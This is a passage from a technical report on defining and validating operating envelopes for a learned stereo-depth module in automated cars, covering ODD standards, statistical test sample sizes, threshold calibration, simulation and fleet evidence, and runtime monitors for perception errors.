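Existing schemes for describing an ODD offer only limited help with the wording. The main ones, PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and ISO 34503 (2023), sort driving conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Rain fits well because it has a unit, millimetres per hour. A smooth wall would come under scenery, as a building or other roadside structure, but neither scheme seems to have an attribute for how much visual detail a surface has or whether that detail repeats.

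The taxonomies describe conditions for a whole vehicle, so this is not a flaw in them. A road authority can say where there are tunnels and how often it rains, but not how many grey levels separate neighbouring pixels on a tunnel wall. Developers can add their own attributes, but they would still need to link each one to something the module's camera can measure.

Aviation has gone further in separating the two levels. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the machine-learning component. Applicants have to define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to any corresponding parameters of the system's operational domain. EASA's ODD is therefore close to what this report calls an operating envelope, whereas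 ISO's ODD applies to the vehicle.

EASA's arrangement works well for the blank wall. The vehicle can have "motorway tunnel" as a condition, and the module can have image texture as one. Tracing one to the other then means measuring wall texture in many motorway tunnels.

### When named conditions miss the failures

A specification of this kind is useful only if its variables predict the network's errors. People choose variables they can name, which may predict those errors poorly. PromptStereo, for example, made fewer errors in fog than in sunshine, though most engineers would expect fog to be a problem.

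Averages within a named condition can also mislead. Suppose developers consider "blank wall" as a boundary because a network gets 6% of distances wrong on blank walls and 2% elsewhere. The error rate on blank walls is 1% for the three quarters in daylight and 21% for the quarter under orange tunnel lamps. If developers exclude all blank walls, they lose many scenes in which the module works very well. If they accept the 6% average and include all blank walls, they include the tunnel scenes with a 21% error rate. A good variable should therefore separate high from low average error rates, with little variation in error among the scenes on each side of the limit.

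Engineers can define the envelope's boundary by attributes of the scene, measurements on the image, or distance in the network's feature space.

Scene attributes, such as "rain" or "smooth wall", are the easiest for people to use. They follow directly from the triggering conditions, and test engineers can find such scenes. Developers can estimate how often cars encounter them, which they need to calculate risk. A map can even show where a tunnel is before the car reaches it.

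One drawback is that attributes describe the world in broad classes. Two engineers may disagree on whether a stained concrete wall is smooth, and the car has to recognise a smooth wall with the same camera that has trouble with it. An attribute can also stand for several differences at once. Patel and Jung test their detector on two collections of recordings, KITTI and nuScenes, which differ in sensor, location and mix of objects. They also trained separate detectors for the two collections. Any of these differences could cause a change in performance, so Patel and Jung use the comparison only as a control.

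Image measurements avoid the disagreement over words. A program can calculate texture, the ratio between the best and second-best match, noise and overexposure for every patch, and it always gets the same result from the same image. The envelope then has sharp limits that the car can check as it drives. But these measurements do not show what an object is, so the polished lorry door passes them all. The limits also apply to only one type of camera, because a new lens or a different exposure setting changes the brightness values.

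A more fundamental problem for a learned module is that a strict texture limit leaves the middle of a blank wall outside the envelope. A network may well perform better there than a patch matcher because it also uses the wall's edges. To include such regions, developers need further measurements, such as the patch's distance from the nearest well-textured edge. They then have to show that errors are low under the conditions those measurements define.

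The third approach uses the network's own description of the image. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. Developers record these for the training images and calculate how far the features of a new image are from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much the feature normally varies. In the simplest case, where the features vary independently, it is

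D² = Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / sᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the new image, and μᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the training images. Suppose there are two features, with means of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. An image with the values 7 and 2 has a distance of 2. An image with the values 5 and 3 differs from the means by only half as much as the first image in raw units, but it has a distance of 5 because the second feature rarely varies that much.

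An advantage of this method is that it may respond to differences nobody has named. If walls under orange lamps were rare in training, images of them may lie far from the other images even if no engineer thought of lamps. However, the distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the network's answer is wrong. A car in an unusual colour may be far from the training images and still cause no difficulty. If blank walls were common in training, the distance is small for the unmarked box in front of such a wall, even though the network's answer is wrong.

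A limit such as "D below 4" is also hard to work with. Nobody can build a test scene with a distance of exactly 4 or explain to the braking team which obstacles the limit excludes. Retraining the network changes its features, so developers have to determine the limit again.

Scene attributes, image measurements and feature distance seem best used for different purposes. The test team can use scene attributes to choose which recordings to collect and to estimate how often each condition occurs, and use image measurements to set the limits. Feature distance can serve as an additional alarm for unfamiliar scenes, though a distance below the alarm threshold does not show that a scene is safe. The team still needs to check that the scene labels match the measurements. If a tenth of the walls labelled "smooth" pass the texture limit, the label and the limit cover different sets of walls, and the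 label gives a wrong estimate of how often the car meets walls that fail the limit.

### An envelope for the stereo module

The stereo camera from the fence example has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.35 metres and image noise σ of 2 grey levels. The patches are 11 by 11 pixels. The car drives at up to 50 kilometres an hour and needs 40 metres to stop in the worst case. Its braking function uses the distance to each patch in the lane ahead.

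The target allows the module to overestimate the distance by more than 10% in at most one encounter in 1,250. The module must also return a distance for at least 95% of the patches inside the envelope. Late braking is the main concern here, but a full specification would add a separate limit for false braking.

These figures determine how far the envelope must extend. An obstacle 40 metres away may appear to be at 44 metres, so the car has to brake as soon as the reported distance falls to 44 metres. If the module reports a distance 10% too small, the car will brake when the obstacle is still 49 metres away, so the envelope has to reach about 50 metres.

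The most distant case determines the texture limit. At 50 metres the disparity is 7 pixels, and an error of 0.64 pixels makes the distance 10% too large. For that error to be at least three standard deviations, the standard deviation of the disparity can be at most 0.21 pixels. By the variance formula for patch matching, the summed squared gradient must then be at least 45 times the noise variance σ². Roughly doubling this for safety gives a limit of 100σ². In units of σ², with the contribution of noise subtracted, the detailed surface in the earlier example scores about 3,000 and the nearly blank one about 1.

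| Condition | Limit for each patch | Typical scenes outside | Response of the braking function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Summed squared gradient, without the noise contribution, at least 100 times σ² | Smooth painted walls, plain trailer sides, fresh snow | Treats the area as a possible obstacle and slows down until radar shows that the lane is clear |
| Ambiguity | Matching cost of the best match at most 0.6 times that of the second best, with a search from 1 to 200 metres | Fences of identical bars, tiled walls, regular rows of windows | Uses the nearest plausible distance |
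| Distance | 5 to 50 metres | A car stopped just ahead, obstacles far down the road | Uses short-range sensors below 5 metres and limits the speed to 50 kilometres an hour |
| Light | At most 2% of pixels overexposed or completely black, and σ no higher than 6 grey levels | Low sun ahead, oncoming headlights, unlit roads | Reduces speed and alerts the driver |

The limits for ambiguity and light are plausible starting values. On the fence, the true match and a false one each have a matching cost of about 970 with this noise, and their ratio will rarely fall below 0.6 by chance. The search has to extend beyond the envelope's range of 5 to 50 metres, or it could miss the ambiguity. If the fence is only 3 metres away, its true disparity is 117 pixels. A search that stops at 5 metres, or 70 pixels, finds only one good match, two bars along at 37 pixels. The fence then appears to be 9.5 metres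 away, with no second match to reveal the error.

The rows also depend on one another. When the camera amplifies its signal at dusk, σ might rise from 2 to 6 grey levels while the contrast in the image stays the same. A wall that scores 450 by day then scores 50, which puts it below the texture limit while the light is still within its own limit. At 25 metres, a quarter as much texture would be enough for the same percentage error. A texture limit that varied with distance would exclude fewer usable patches, but a single number is easier to test and to explain to the braking team.

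A small conventional matcher should calculate the texture and ambiguity values from the camera images, separately from the network. Developers can then retrain the network without changing the definitions, although they have to test each new version against the limits again. The texture value comes from a formula for patch matching, so a learned module might meet the target with much less texture or miss it even with more. Developers can find out only by testing the module on recordings with known distances.

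Some hazards fall within all four limits. For example, each patch of the polished lorry door meets every row of the table when the door is 20 metres ahead. The envelope therefore has to exclude mirror-like surfaces explicitly. The module cannot measure whether a surface is mirror-like, so it cannot warn the braking function about one. The braking function therefore has to compare every distance with that from another sensor, such as the radar, even when all four measurements are within their limits.

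## What evidence would show that the envelope holds?

An operating envelope is a claim about error rates. A single average error rate over many recorded drives cannot show that the envelope holds, even if it meets the performance target, because the average depends on which conditions the test team happened to record as well as on how good the module is.

### The average depends on the mix

If the conditions do not overlap and together cover all recordings, the total error rate A is a weighted sum:

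A = Σ π_c × A_c

Here A_c is the error rate in condition c, and π_c is the share of recordings made in that condition. Suppose a stereo module gets the distance badly wrong for 0.5% of obstacles with good texture and for 20% of obstacles with almost no texture.

| | Share of low-texture obstacles | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test recordings from suburban roads | 2% | 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.9% |
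| Use on a route with many tunnels | 15% | 0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 20% = 3.4% |

The module meets a limit of 1% in testing but exceeds it more than threefold in use, although the module has not changed. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so a module that meets the limit in each condition separately also meets it under any mix of conditions. Patel and Jung note that this holds only if the scenes within each condition resemble those in the recordings. If all the blank walls in the test were in daylight, for example, the module could meet the limit for the condition "blank wall" in testing and still exceed it in use.

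In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) use this sum to connect a detector's errors with crashes. In their example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour, and the car's lidar detector stops detecting the vehicle, which interrupts the braking. From physics and simulation, they conclude that a crash requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. They then treat crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres, separately from all others.

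| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that share (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses, per million approaches | 11.5 | 2,060 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total, per million approaches | 11 | 89 |

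Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the total, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than in other scenes. Their bound is high only because 67 frames are too few for a precise estimate. It would make sense to record more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector.

The total of 100 per million approaches is also a weak result. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres, so the bound would permit a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The step from single frames to 14 misses also treats each miss as independent of the last. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. A plain white trailer could well be such a case for a camera. If the detector missed one car in a thousand this way, the true figure would be at least 1,000 per million, ten times the calculated bound.

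Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a running estimate for each situation, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and update it as recordings arrive. With a neutral starting assumption, the estimated share of objects found is

(found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

They applied this to YOLOv12, a camera-based detector, on driving images from the BDD100K collection. Across all images, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22, and its estimated detection rate was 25%. This weakness cannot be seen from the overall rate.

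Estimates for rare situations depend heavily on the starting assumption. The data contained a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the formula gives an estimated detection rate of 33%. With an optimistic starting assumption of 90%, it would give 60%. Herd and colleagues regard this dependence as desirable because their method also reports very high uncertainty in such cases, but that helps only if whoever uses the estimate looks at the uncertainty too.

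They also combined the situations into one weighted figure, which was again 65.3% because they took the weights from the same images. The weighting changes this figure only when developers supply each situation's frequency on the roads where the cars will drive.

### How many recordings a claim needs

Suppose a module's true error rate is exactly at the limit α. The chance that n independent recordings contain no error is (1 − α)^n. To rule out such a module with an error probability of at most δ′, testers need enough recordings to push this chance down to δ′:

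(1 − α)^n ≤ δ′, which gives n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α)

Patel and Jung apply this bound twice, once to the data used to select an uncertainty threshold and once to fresh data used to test it. They allow an error probability of 5% for the selection and 2.5% for the test, because in the test they divide the 5% between two possible mistakes: wrongly finding that the module meets the target and wrongly finding that it does not.

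| Limit on the error rate | Units to select a threshold (δ′ = 0.05) | Units to test it (δ′ = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These numbers are minimums and apply only if no errors occur. If each recording is scored as right or wrong, one error raises the required number of recordings from 299 to 473. A module also needs a true error rate well below the limit to have a fair chance of making no errors. At 0.5%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 recordings without an error, compared with 74% at 0.1%.

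The bound applies to each condition separately, so the number of recordings needed grows with the number of conditions. At a limit of 1%, testing all 252 situations in the camera-degradation grids of Shahbeigi and colleagues would take about 93,000 independent recordings. A safety argument that relies on many results at once must also divide the permitted error probability among them, but this adds comparatively few recordings. For ten conditions, the minimum for each test rises from 368 recordings to 597.

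### Selecting a threshold with a guarantee

Developers usually have to choose a threshold from many candidates, and the one that looks best may owe its result to luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating the choice as a series of statistical tests. In the version that Patel and Jung use, it works as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, list the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
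2. For each candidate, assume that its true error rate is above the limit α.
3. Compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing such a good result if that assumption were true.
4. Start with the strictest candidate and continue as long as the p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed.

For a measured error rate R below the limit, the p-value is the smaller of two bounds:

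p = min{ exp(−n × h), e × P(X ≤ nR) }, with h = R ln(R/α) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − α))

X is the number of errors in n draws that each go wrong with probability α, and nR is rounded up to a whole number. When R is zero, the first bound equals (1 − α)^n, so the minimum sample size above follows from this test.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 independent recordings, a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05. A recording counts as an error if the module accepts a badly wrong distance in it.

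| Uncertainty threshold | Recordings with an error | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00004 | Passes |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.001 | Passes |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.027 | Passes and becomes the threshold |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.078 | Fails, so testing stops |

Testing several candidate thresholds does not raise the 5% bound on the chance of error, because the procedure goes wrong only if the first candidate that truly exceeds the limit passes its test. As long as the order of testing is chosen before anyone sees the results, the true error rate at the selected threshold is within the limit with a probability of at least 95%, regardless of the network's internal structure.

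Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler rule. It chooses the most lenient setting λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss on a single recording, which is 1 if a recording is either right or wrong. The second term counts the next, unseen encounter as having that loss. With 1,000 recordings and a limit of 1%, the rule allows nine errors, whereas *Learn then Test* allowed three. With no errors, 99 recordings are enough instead of 299.

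Conformal risk control has a weaker requirement, but its guarantee is also weaker because it limits the error only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of missed pixels in images of intestinal polyps to 10%, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although part of that variation comes from the limited number of test images. A car maker calibrates a module once and then sells it in large numbers, so a guarantee about that particular calibration seems more suitable.

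Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. The share of accepted detections that are wrong violates this requirement. If a frame has one correct and one wrong detection, a stricter threshold may reject only the correct one, raising the share from 50% to 100%. The 2022 paper proves that the rule can then fail by almost any amount. Its remedy is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter setting, which is safe but can be very cautious. Applying the same replacement to the average loss is less cautious, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the guarantee is then only asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the amount of data grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof needs the requirement only to establish that the selection is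 stable. *Learn then Test* does not need the requirement.

Both methods assume that the calibration data and the encounters in use come from the same distribution. The guarantee for a threshold calibrated on dry roads therefore does not extend to rain, however much dry-road data is recorded.

### A threshold moved to other conditions

Patel and Jung tested what happens when the condition changes. Their detector is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, a common design for finding objects in lidar data, each trained from a different random starting point. One measure of uncertainty rises when the four networks disagree about a car's position and size, and a second rises when their confidence falls. They used one ensemble for the KITTI dataset and another for nuScenes, which includes scenes in rain.

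They selected each threshold with *Learn then Test* in one condition and then used it unchanged in another. The changes were between near and far detections, between clear weather and rain, and between the two data sets, each in both directions. From the new condition's test data they computed a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones. There are three possible outcomes:

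| Outcome | Confidence interval | Meaning for the target in the new condition |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely within the limit | Evidence that the module meets it |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Evidence that the module does not meet it |
| Not determined | Includes values on both sides | No statement |

If even the strictest candidate threshold fails in the first condition, there is no threshold to move. This happened in every case at limits of 0.1% and 0.01%.

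The results depend heavily on what counts as one independent unit. When Patel and Jung counted frames, 168 of 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable, but only 5 were when they counted whole recorded sequences. All five were on nuScenes and showed that the module met a limit of 10%, which they had included only for exploration. So few outcomes qualified because the datasets contain too few sequences. The nuScenes validation set has 150 and the KITTI one has 45, while a limit of 1% requires at least 299 for the selection alone. Rain had even fewer, with 9 to 12 sequences in each part of the data.

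Sequences are a sounder unit of analysis than frames, because consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars from nearly the same place. The frame results are therefore suggestive at best, but they include several reasons for caution about relying on a threshold.

At the 1% limit, every moved threshold with an applicable outcome retained at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the new condition did little better, with a median retention of at most 33%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the strict limit and the quality of the detector, not from moving the threshold. On nuScenes, after about half the usual training, the ensemble found only 40% of the annotated cars before any threshold was applied, so a retention of 29% would leave the motion planner with about 12% of the cars.

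The frame results also show why AUROC, a popular quality measure, is poor evidence for an envelope. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well an uncertainty score separates correct from wrong detections, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC rose slightly from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain. Yet with a threshold selected for a 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%.

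Errors can increase even when separation stays the same, because a larger share of detections may be wrong before a threshold is applied. That share was 42% in rain and 33% in clear weather. For every 100 detections in clear weather, a threshold that accepts half of the correct detections and a tenth of the wrong ones would accept 33.5 correct and 3.3 wrong ones, so 9% of the accepted detections would be wrong. In rain it would accept 29 correct and 4.2 wrong ones, so 13% would be wrong. The wrong detections in rain were also distributed differently across frames, which added to the increase in errors. Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the increase, since the rain scenes also differ in location and traffic.

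In the move from nuScenes to KITTI, the threshold failed even at the 1% limit, although AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905. The second ensemble's members generally agreed more closely, so a value that indicated a fairly certain detection on nuScenes was a lenient threshold on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. AUROC indicated a problem only for moves to far distance, where separation did get worse.

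These results cover only lidar, one network design and one class of object. The percentages don't apply to a stereo camera, for which distance and rain cause different errors. The statistical points still apply. The minimum sample size holds for any sensor, consecutive camera images are just as dependent as consecutive lidar frames, and a camera module can also meet a target by rejecting nearly everything.

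### How many walls and fences?

The example envelope for the stereo module excludes surfaces below a texture limit. A developer who believes the network works on blank walls and wants to include them must show that errors on such walls are rare. If the limit is 1%, this takes 368 separate walls without a single badly wrong distance, plus another 299 if the same project also has to select a threshold. Fences need their own 667 sites, because good results on walls are not evidence that the network works on repeating bars. The example envelope sets a stricter target of one overestimate in 1,250 encounters, which raises the 368 to 4,610.

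A camera that films one wall for 20 seconds at 30 images a second produces 600 images, but they count roughly once. The paint, the lamps and the camera are the same throughout, so if the network misjudges the wall in one image, it probably does so in most. Statisticians estimate the number of effectively independent images as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two images of the same wall. With ρ = 0.9, the 600 images are worth 1.1 independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.1 they are worth only 10.

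Results from separate walls can also be correlated. Fifty identical panels of a noise barrier count as closer to one site than to fifty, and the walls of one tunnel share their paint and lighting. Testing the same wall again at night gives information about lighting but not about other walls. The sites should also be a random sample of the places where the cars will drive, because 368 walls in one city support a claim only about that city.

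Collecting enough of these obstacles in ordinary traffic is impractical. At the rates assumed earlier, the example car would meet a blank or repeating obstacle that requires braking once every 500,000 kilometres, so it would need 184 million kilometres to collect 368. Walls beside the road are far easier to find, and a laser scanner can usually measure their true distances. But they only partly substitute for a wall across the lane, because the car sees them at a shallow angle, which changes the texture in the image.

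### Simulation, staged tests and fleet data

Simulation can produce thousands of rare scenes overnight. Their value as evidence depends on whether the simulator must reproduce the perception errors or only their consequences.

The second task is easier. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) limited a simulated lidar's range to fixed distances. At 45 metres or more, nothing hazardous happened. At 30 metres, 66% of the runs ended in a collision, and at 20 and 15 metres all of them did. Salay and colleagues suggest inserting missed detections into simulated drives to estimate how many lead to a crash. Neither test needs realistic images, because the experimenters introduce the errors themselves.

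Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues calculated risk by multiplying their collision rates by the severity of the crash and the probability of each visibility level. The risk was highest at 20 metres because they assumed that 15 metres was rarer. However, they took these probabilities from a simple exponential formula instead of measuring them, so using them as weights brings back the original difficulty with averages. Each one is also the probability of reaching at least a given level, so adding up the risks would count the worst cases more than once.

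Measuring how often a camera module errs on a simulated wall is much harder, because the simulated image has to be accurate down to faint stains and camera noise. One check is to rebuild real sites in the simulator and run the module on both versions. Matching failure rates are not enough, because the module may fail on different walls in each version. If it fails on 10 of 100 real walls and on 10 of the 100 simulated copies, but only one wall is in both groups, the overlap is what chance alone would produce. The simulator then reproduces the failure rate but gives no information about which walls are difficult.

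If real and simulated results match at all 100 sites, the earlier bound still allows a mismatch at up to 3% of other sites. Even a million simulated walls could not then establish an error rate of 0.08%, because the possible mismatch rate is far higher than that.

Some methods deliberately make failures more common. In *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process*, Cai (2024) trained the other cars in a simulated underground garage to drive in ways that make a camera-and-lidar detector fail. This helps testers find and repair weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in real garages unless testers weight each scene by its probability in reality divided by its probability in the simulation, so that scenes the simulation overproduces count for less. The test car also drove one fixed route through one garage, so for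 a claim about concrete walls, all the failures are evidence from a single site.

Staged tests on a track use the real camera and real light at exactly known distances. Testers can replace a panel in minutes and vary its contrast in small steps, which makes a track the best place to work out where to set a texture limit. But testers choose the panels, so the panels are not a random sample of walls on the road, and 368 runs towards the same panel again count as close to one independent observation.

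Track tests are more persuasive when the module fails, because the minimum sample size applies only to showing that a module meets a limit. If the true error rate on such panels were 1%, a module would misjudge 5 of 10 independent panels only about once in 40 million tests of this size, so that result practically rules out a 1% rate. A few dozen well-chosen panels can therefore justify excluding a condition from the envelope, but they are too few to justify including one at this limit.

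Fleet data come closest to actual use. Herd and colleagues describe running a module in shadow mode, where the car records the module's output but does not act on it. A large fleet passes many different walls, and its data also show how often each condition occurs, which gives the weights for the sum. The weakness is that data from ordinary cars do not include the true distance. If the cars save only scenes in which the camera and radar disagree, the data will miss the errors that both sensors share. The recordings also need labels for the conditions. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled data in an experiment, they found that moving even a little clear-weather data into a rare fog condition made the detector seem noticeably better in fog.

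After the network changes, developers can replay existing recordings with the new version, but they cannot carry over the old version's error counts. Herd and colleagues concede that their method weights old and new evidence equally, so it may give too much confidence if performance has drifted. If a team retrains repeatedly until the module passes on the same 368 walls, those walls have in effect become training data, and the test needs new ones.

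It seems best to combine several sources of evidence. Track tests can locate the envelope's limit, recordings from randomly chosen real sites can test the error rate within it, and simulation with inserted errors can estimate how the remaining errors affect the vehicle. Testers may record rare conditions far more often than they occur, as Patel and Jung recommend, if they report each condition separately and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in real traffic.

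### Is numerical proof worth attempting?

The main objection is that collecting enough statistical evidence for a whole vehicle is not feasible. Cai cites an estimate that it would take at least 14.2 billion kilometres to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have 20% fewer accidents than human drivers. Herd and colleagues also call proof by mileage impractical. They add that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for an entire system, and that safety arguments there combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

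A second objection is that no list of conditions is complete, and this is harder to answer with more data. Herd and colleagues state that their combined figure cannot account for scenarios that nobody has encountered or imagined. A percentage that looks exact can hide this gap, as well as the assumptions about independence and frequency that it depends on.

Still, without the numbers, developers would have only statements like those in the owner's manual, which no test can contradict. Thousands of nuScenes frames might also pass for proof, and nobody would notice that a dozen rain sequences cannot support any of the limits. Because a team can calculate the minimum amount of data it needs before recording begins, it can find out early that it cannot collect enough to support a claim and make a more limited one.

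For a single module and a few conditions, a limit of 1% looks achievable, since several hundred walls can be tested in months with enough money. Stricter limits probably require a second sensor. If the camera misjudges at most 1% of walls and the radar misses at most 5% of the walls the camera misjudges, both fail on no more than 0.05% of walls, which is within the one-in-1,250 target. Demonstrating the radar's 5% limit takes only 72 sites without a miss, but they must be sites where the camera failed. Testing the radar on 72 ordinary walls would assume that the two sensors fail independently, but a smooth wall that gives the camera nothing to match may also reflect the radar beam away from the car.

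## Which signals can tell a module that it is leaving its envelope?

However many walls a team tests before release, the car will sooner or later meet conditions outside the envelope. A runtime monitor is a component that judges during operation whether the car can rely on a perception output. It may answer one of three questions: whether the input is unlike the training data (an out-of-distribution input), whether the output is probably wrong, or whether conditions are outside the stated limits. For a lens covered in mud, the answer to all three is yes. In other scenes the answers differ:

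| Scene | Unusual input? | Wrong output? | Outside the envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry in a bright pattern that no training image contains, at a correctly measured distance | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary parked car whose distance the network overestimates by 15% | No | Yes | No |
| A plain tunnel wall, common in training, which the network fills in correctly from its edges | No | No | Yes |

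The parked car does not contradict the envelope, because the target for the example stereo module allows one such overestimate in 1,250 encounters. The most useful signal for the braking function would show whether the output is wrong. But the car cannot check a distance estimate without the true distance, so every monitor relies on a substitute. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) groups the substitutes into past experience, inconsistencies between outputs, and the network's own uncertainty. If the envelope consists of measurable limits, a more direct option is to compute those measurements while driving.

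### Measuring the stated conditions

Measuring texture by summing squared gradients takes a few dozen additions and multiplications per pixel. RAFT-Stereo needs about 12 million operations per pixel, based on the count for small test images in *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (Tang, Damaraju and Zickler, 2026). The texture check flags the blank wall but not the fence of identical bars. With a learned module, it will also raise many false alarms, because the network often gets the middle of a blank wall right.

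Some developers set a fixed limit on distance. *PointWorld* (2026), a project on robot manipulation, takes its depth from FoundationStereo and reports that the estimates are inaccurate in distant regions, especially textureless ones such as walls. It therefore accepts only depths from 0 to 4 metres and marks each pixel as valid or invalid. This is sensible for a robot arm, but the limit applies to the estimated depth, so if the network estimates 3 metres for a wall that is 10 metres away, the wrong value passes. The distance limit in the example envelope has the same weakness.

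A monitor can also check whether a sensor returned a usable reading. Reflective surfaces in corridors, for example, can cause invalid depth readings. The indoor robot in *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) filters these out and fills the gaps with depth that a network estimates from a single image. Because this network has its own operating envelope, the robot needs a monitor for the estimated depth too.

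A module can use data from past visits to a place instead of image measurements. Rahman and colleagues describe work by Gurau and colleagues, who used earlier visits to predict how well a pedestrian detector would perform at a location, then granted or denied the robot autonomy based on that prediction. A map of tunnels with plain walls could similarly warn a car well before the first wall came into view, but it would not help with a white trailer, which has no fixed location.

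### An integrity metric for event cameras

An event camera does not record whole images. Each pixel reports an event when its brightness has changed by more than a set threshold, with a timing accurate to microseconds. de Miranda Neto (2026), in *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams Toward SOTIF-Compliant Perception*, proposes a way to check this stream without running a detector on it. The software gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 that decays with the time since its last event. It predicts the same map from the car's own motion and computes the Pearson correlation between the observed values x and the predicted values y:

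r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A correlation near 1 means the stream fits the prediction, and a correlation below 0.4 raises an alarm. In a half-second simulation, a disc moved across a textured background, and the light dropped by about 85% for a tenth of a second, as at a tunnel entrance. The correlation was about 0.93 before the drop, fell below 0 during it and recovered within about 30 milliseconds of its end.

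The simulation made the task easy because the prediction came from a second run of the same scene without the tunnel, so it already contained the background and the disc. A real car would have to predict them from its motion and what it had seen so far. De Miranda Neto calls the result an illustration on synthetic data and names tests on real recordings as the next step.

He considers it an advantage that the metric does not depend on a perception task, and argues that ISO 21448 requires this. That argument is doubtful, because the standard is about hazardous behaviour, and a perfectly coherent stream can still lead to a wrong distance. The fence's bars, for example, produce many events exactly where the car's motion predicts them, so the metric raises no alarm while the stereo module matches the wrong bar. A blank wall produces hardly any events, so the correlation mostly reflects noise.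 A low value is also ambiguous. According to de Miranda Neto, it can come from a miscalibrated threshold or from an obstacle that was missing from the prediction, so a car should not discard the data when the alarm is raised.

### Checking the match

The ratio between the best and second-best matching costs detects the fence, provided the search covers more than one bar. A patch matcher needs almost no extra computation for this ratio, since it has already computed every matching cost. A network has comparable values in its cost volume, but it then refines the disparity many times, so a ratio from the cost volume describes the initial match and not the distance that the braking function receives. This is another reason to use a small separate matcher for the measurement.

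Huang's matcher performs the left-right check by searching back from the right image to the left. The check needs a disparity map for each view, so a network has to run twice. For Fast-FoundationStereo, that would raise the time per image pair from 49 to about 98 milliseconds.

Separate passes disagree on some difficult surfaces. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) shows examples from FoundationStereo with transparent and reflective objects, lens flare and textureless regions. They were chosen because the paper's method makes a visible difference there, so they do not indicate how often the check would fire. The method links the two passes so that their results agree. On transparent and reflective objects, it usually settles on the nearest surface, which is safer for braking. But linking the passes weakens the check as a monitor, because they can agree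 on a wrong distance. A developer who uses this method needs another signal for the cases in which separate passes would have disagreed.

Even without a link, agreement between two passes of one network is weak evidence. Both passes use the same learned prior, so they may fill in the blank wall with the same flat surface or make the same false match on the fence. Some confidence measures make this worse by scoring disparities higher when they fit their neighbours, although wrong distances can be as smooth as correct ones.

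Comparing stereo with a different depth cue is more promising. *Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching* (2025) uses relative depth from a single image to rate disparities. The method has no trained parameters, and its reported accuracy is comparable to that of recent supervised methods. Such a comparison might reveal the error at the foot of the fence's bars. If stereo puts the fence at 53 metres when it stands at 35, the road just behind it appears nearer than the fence, although the bars visibly cover that road. The comparison would not reveal the unmarked box in front of a blank wall, because both cues fail there.

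### Disagreement and spread

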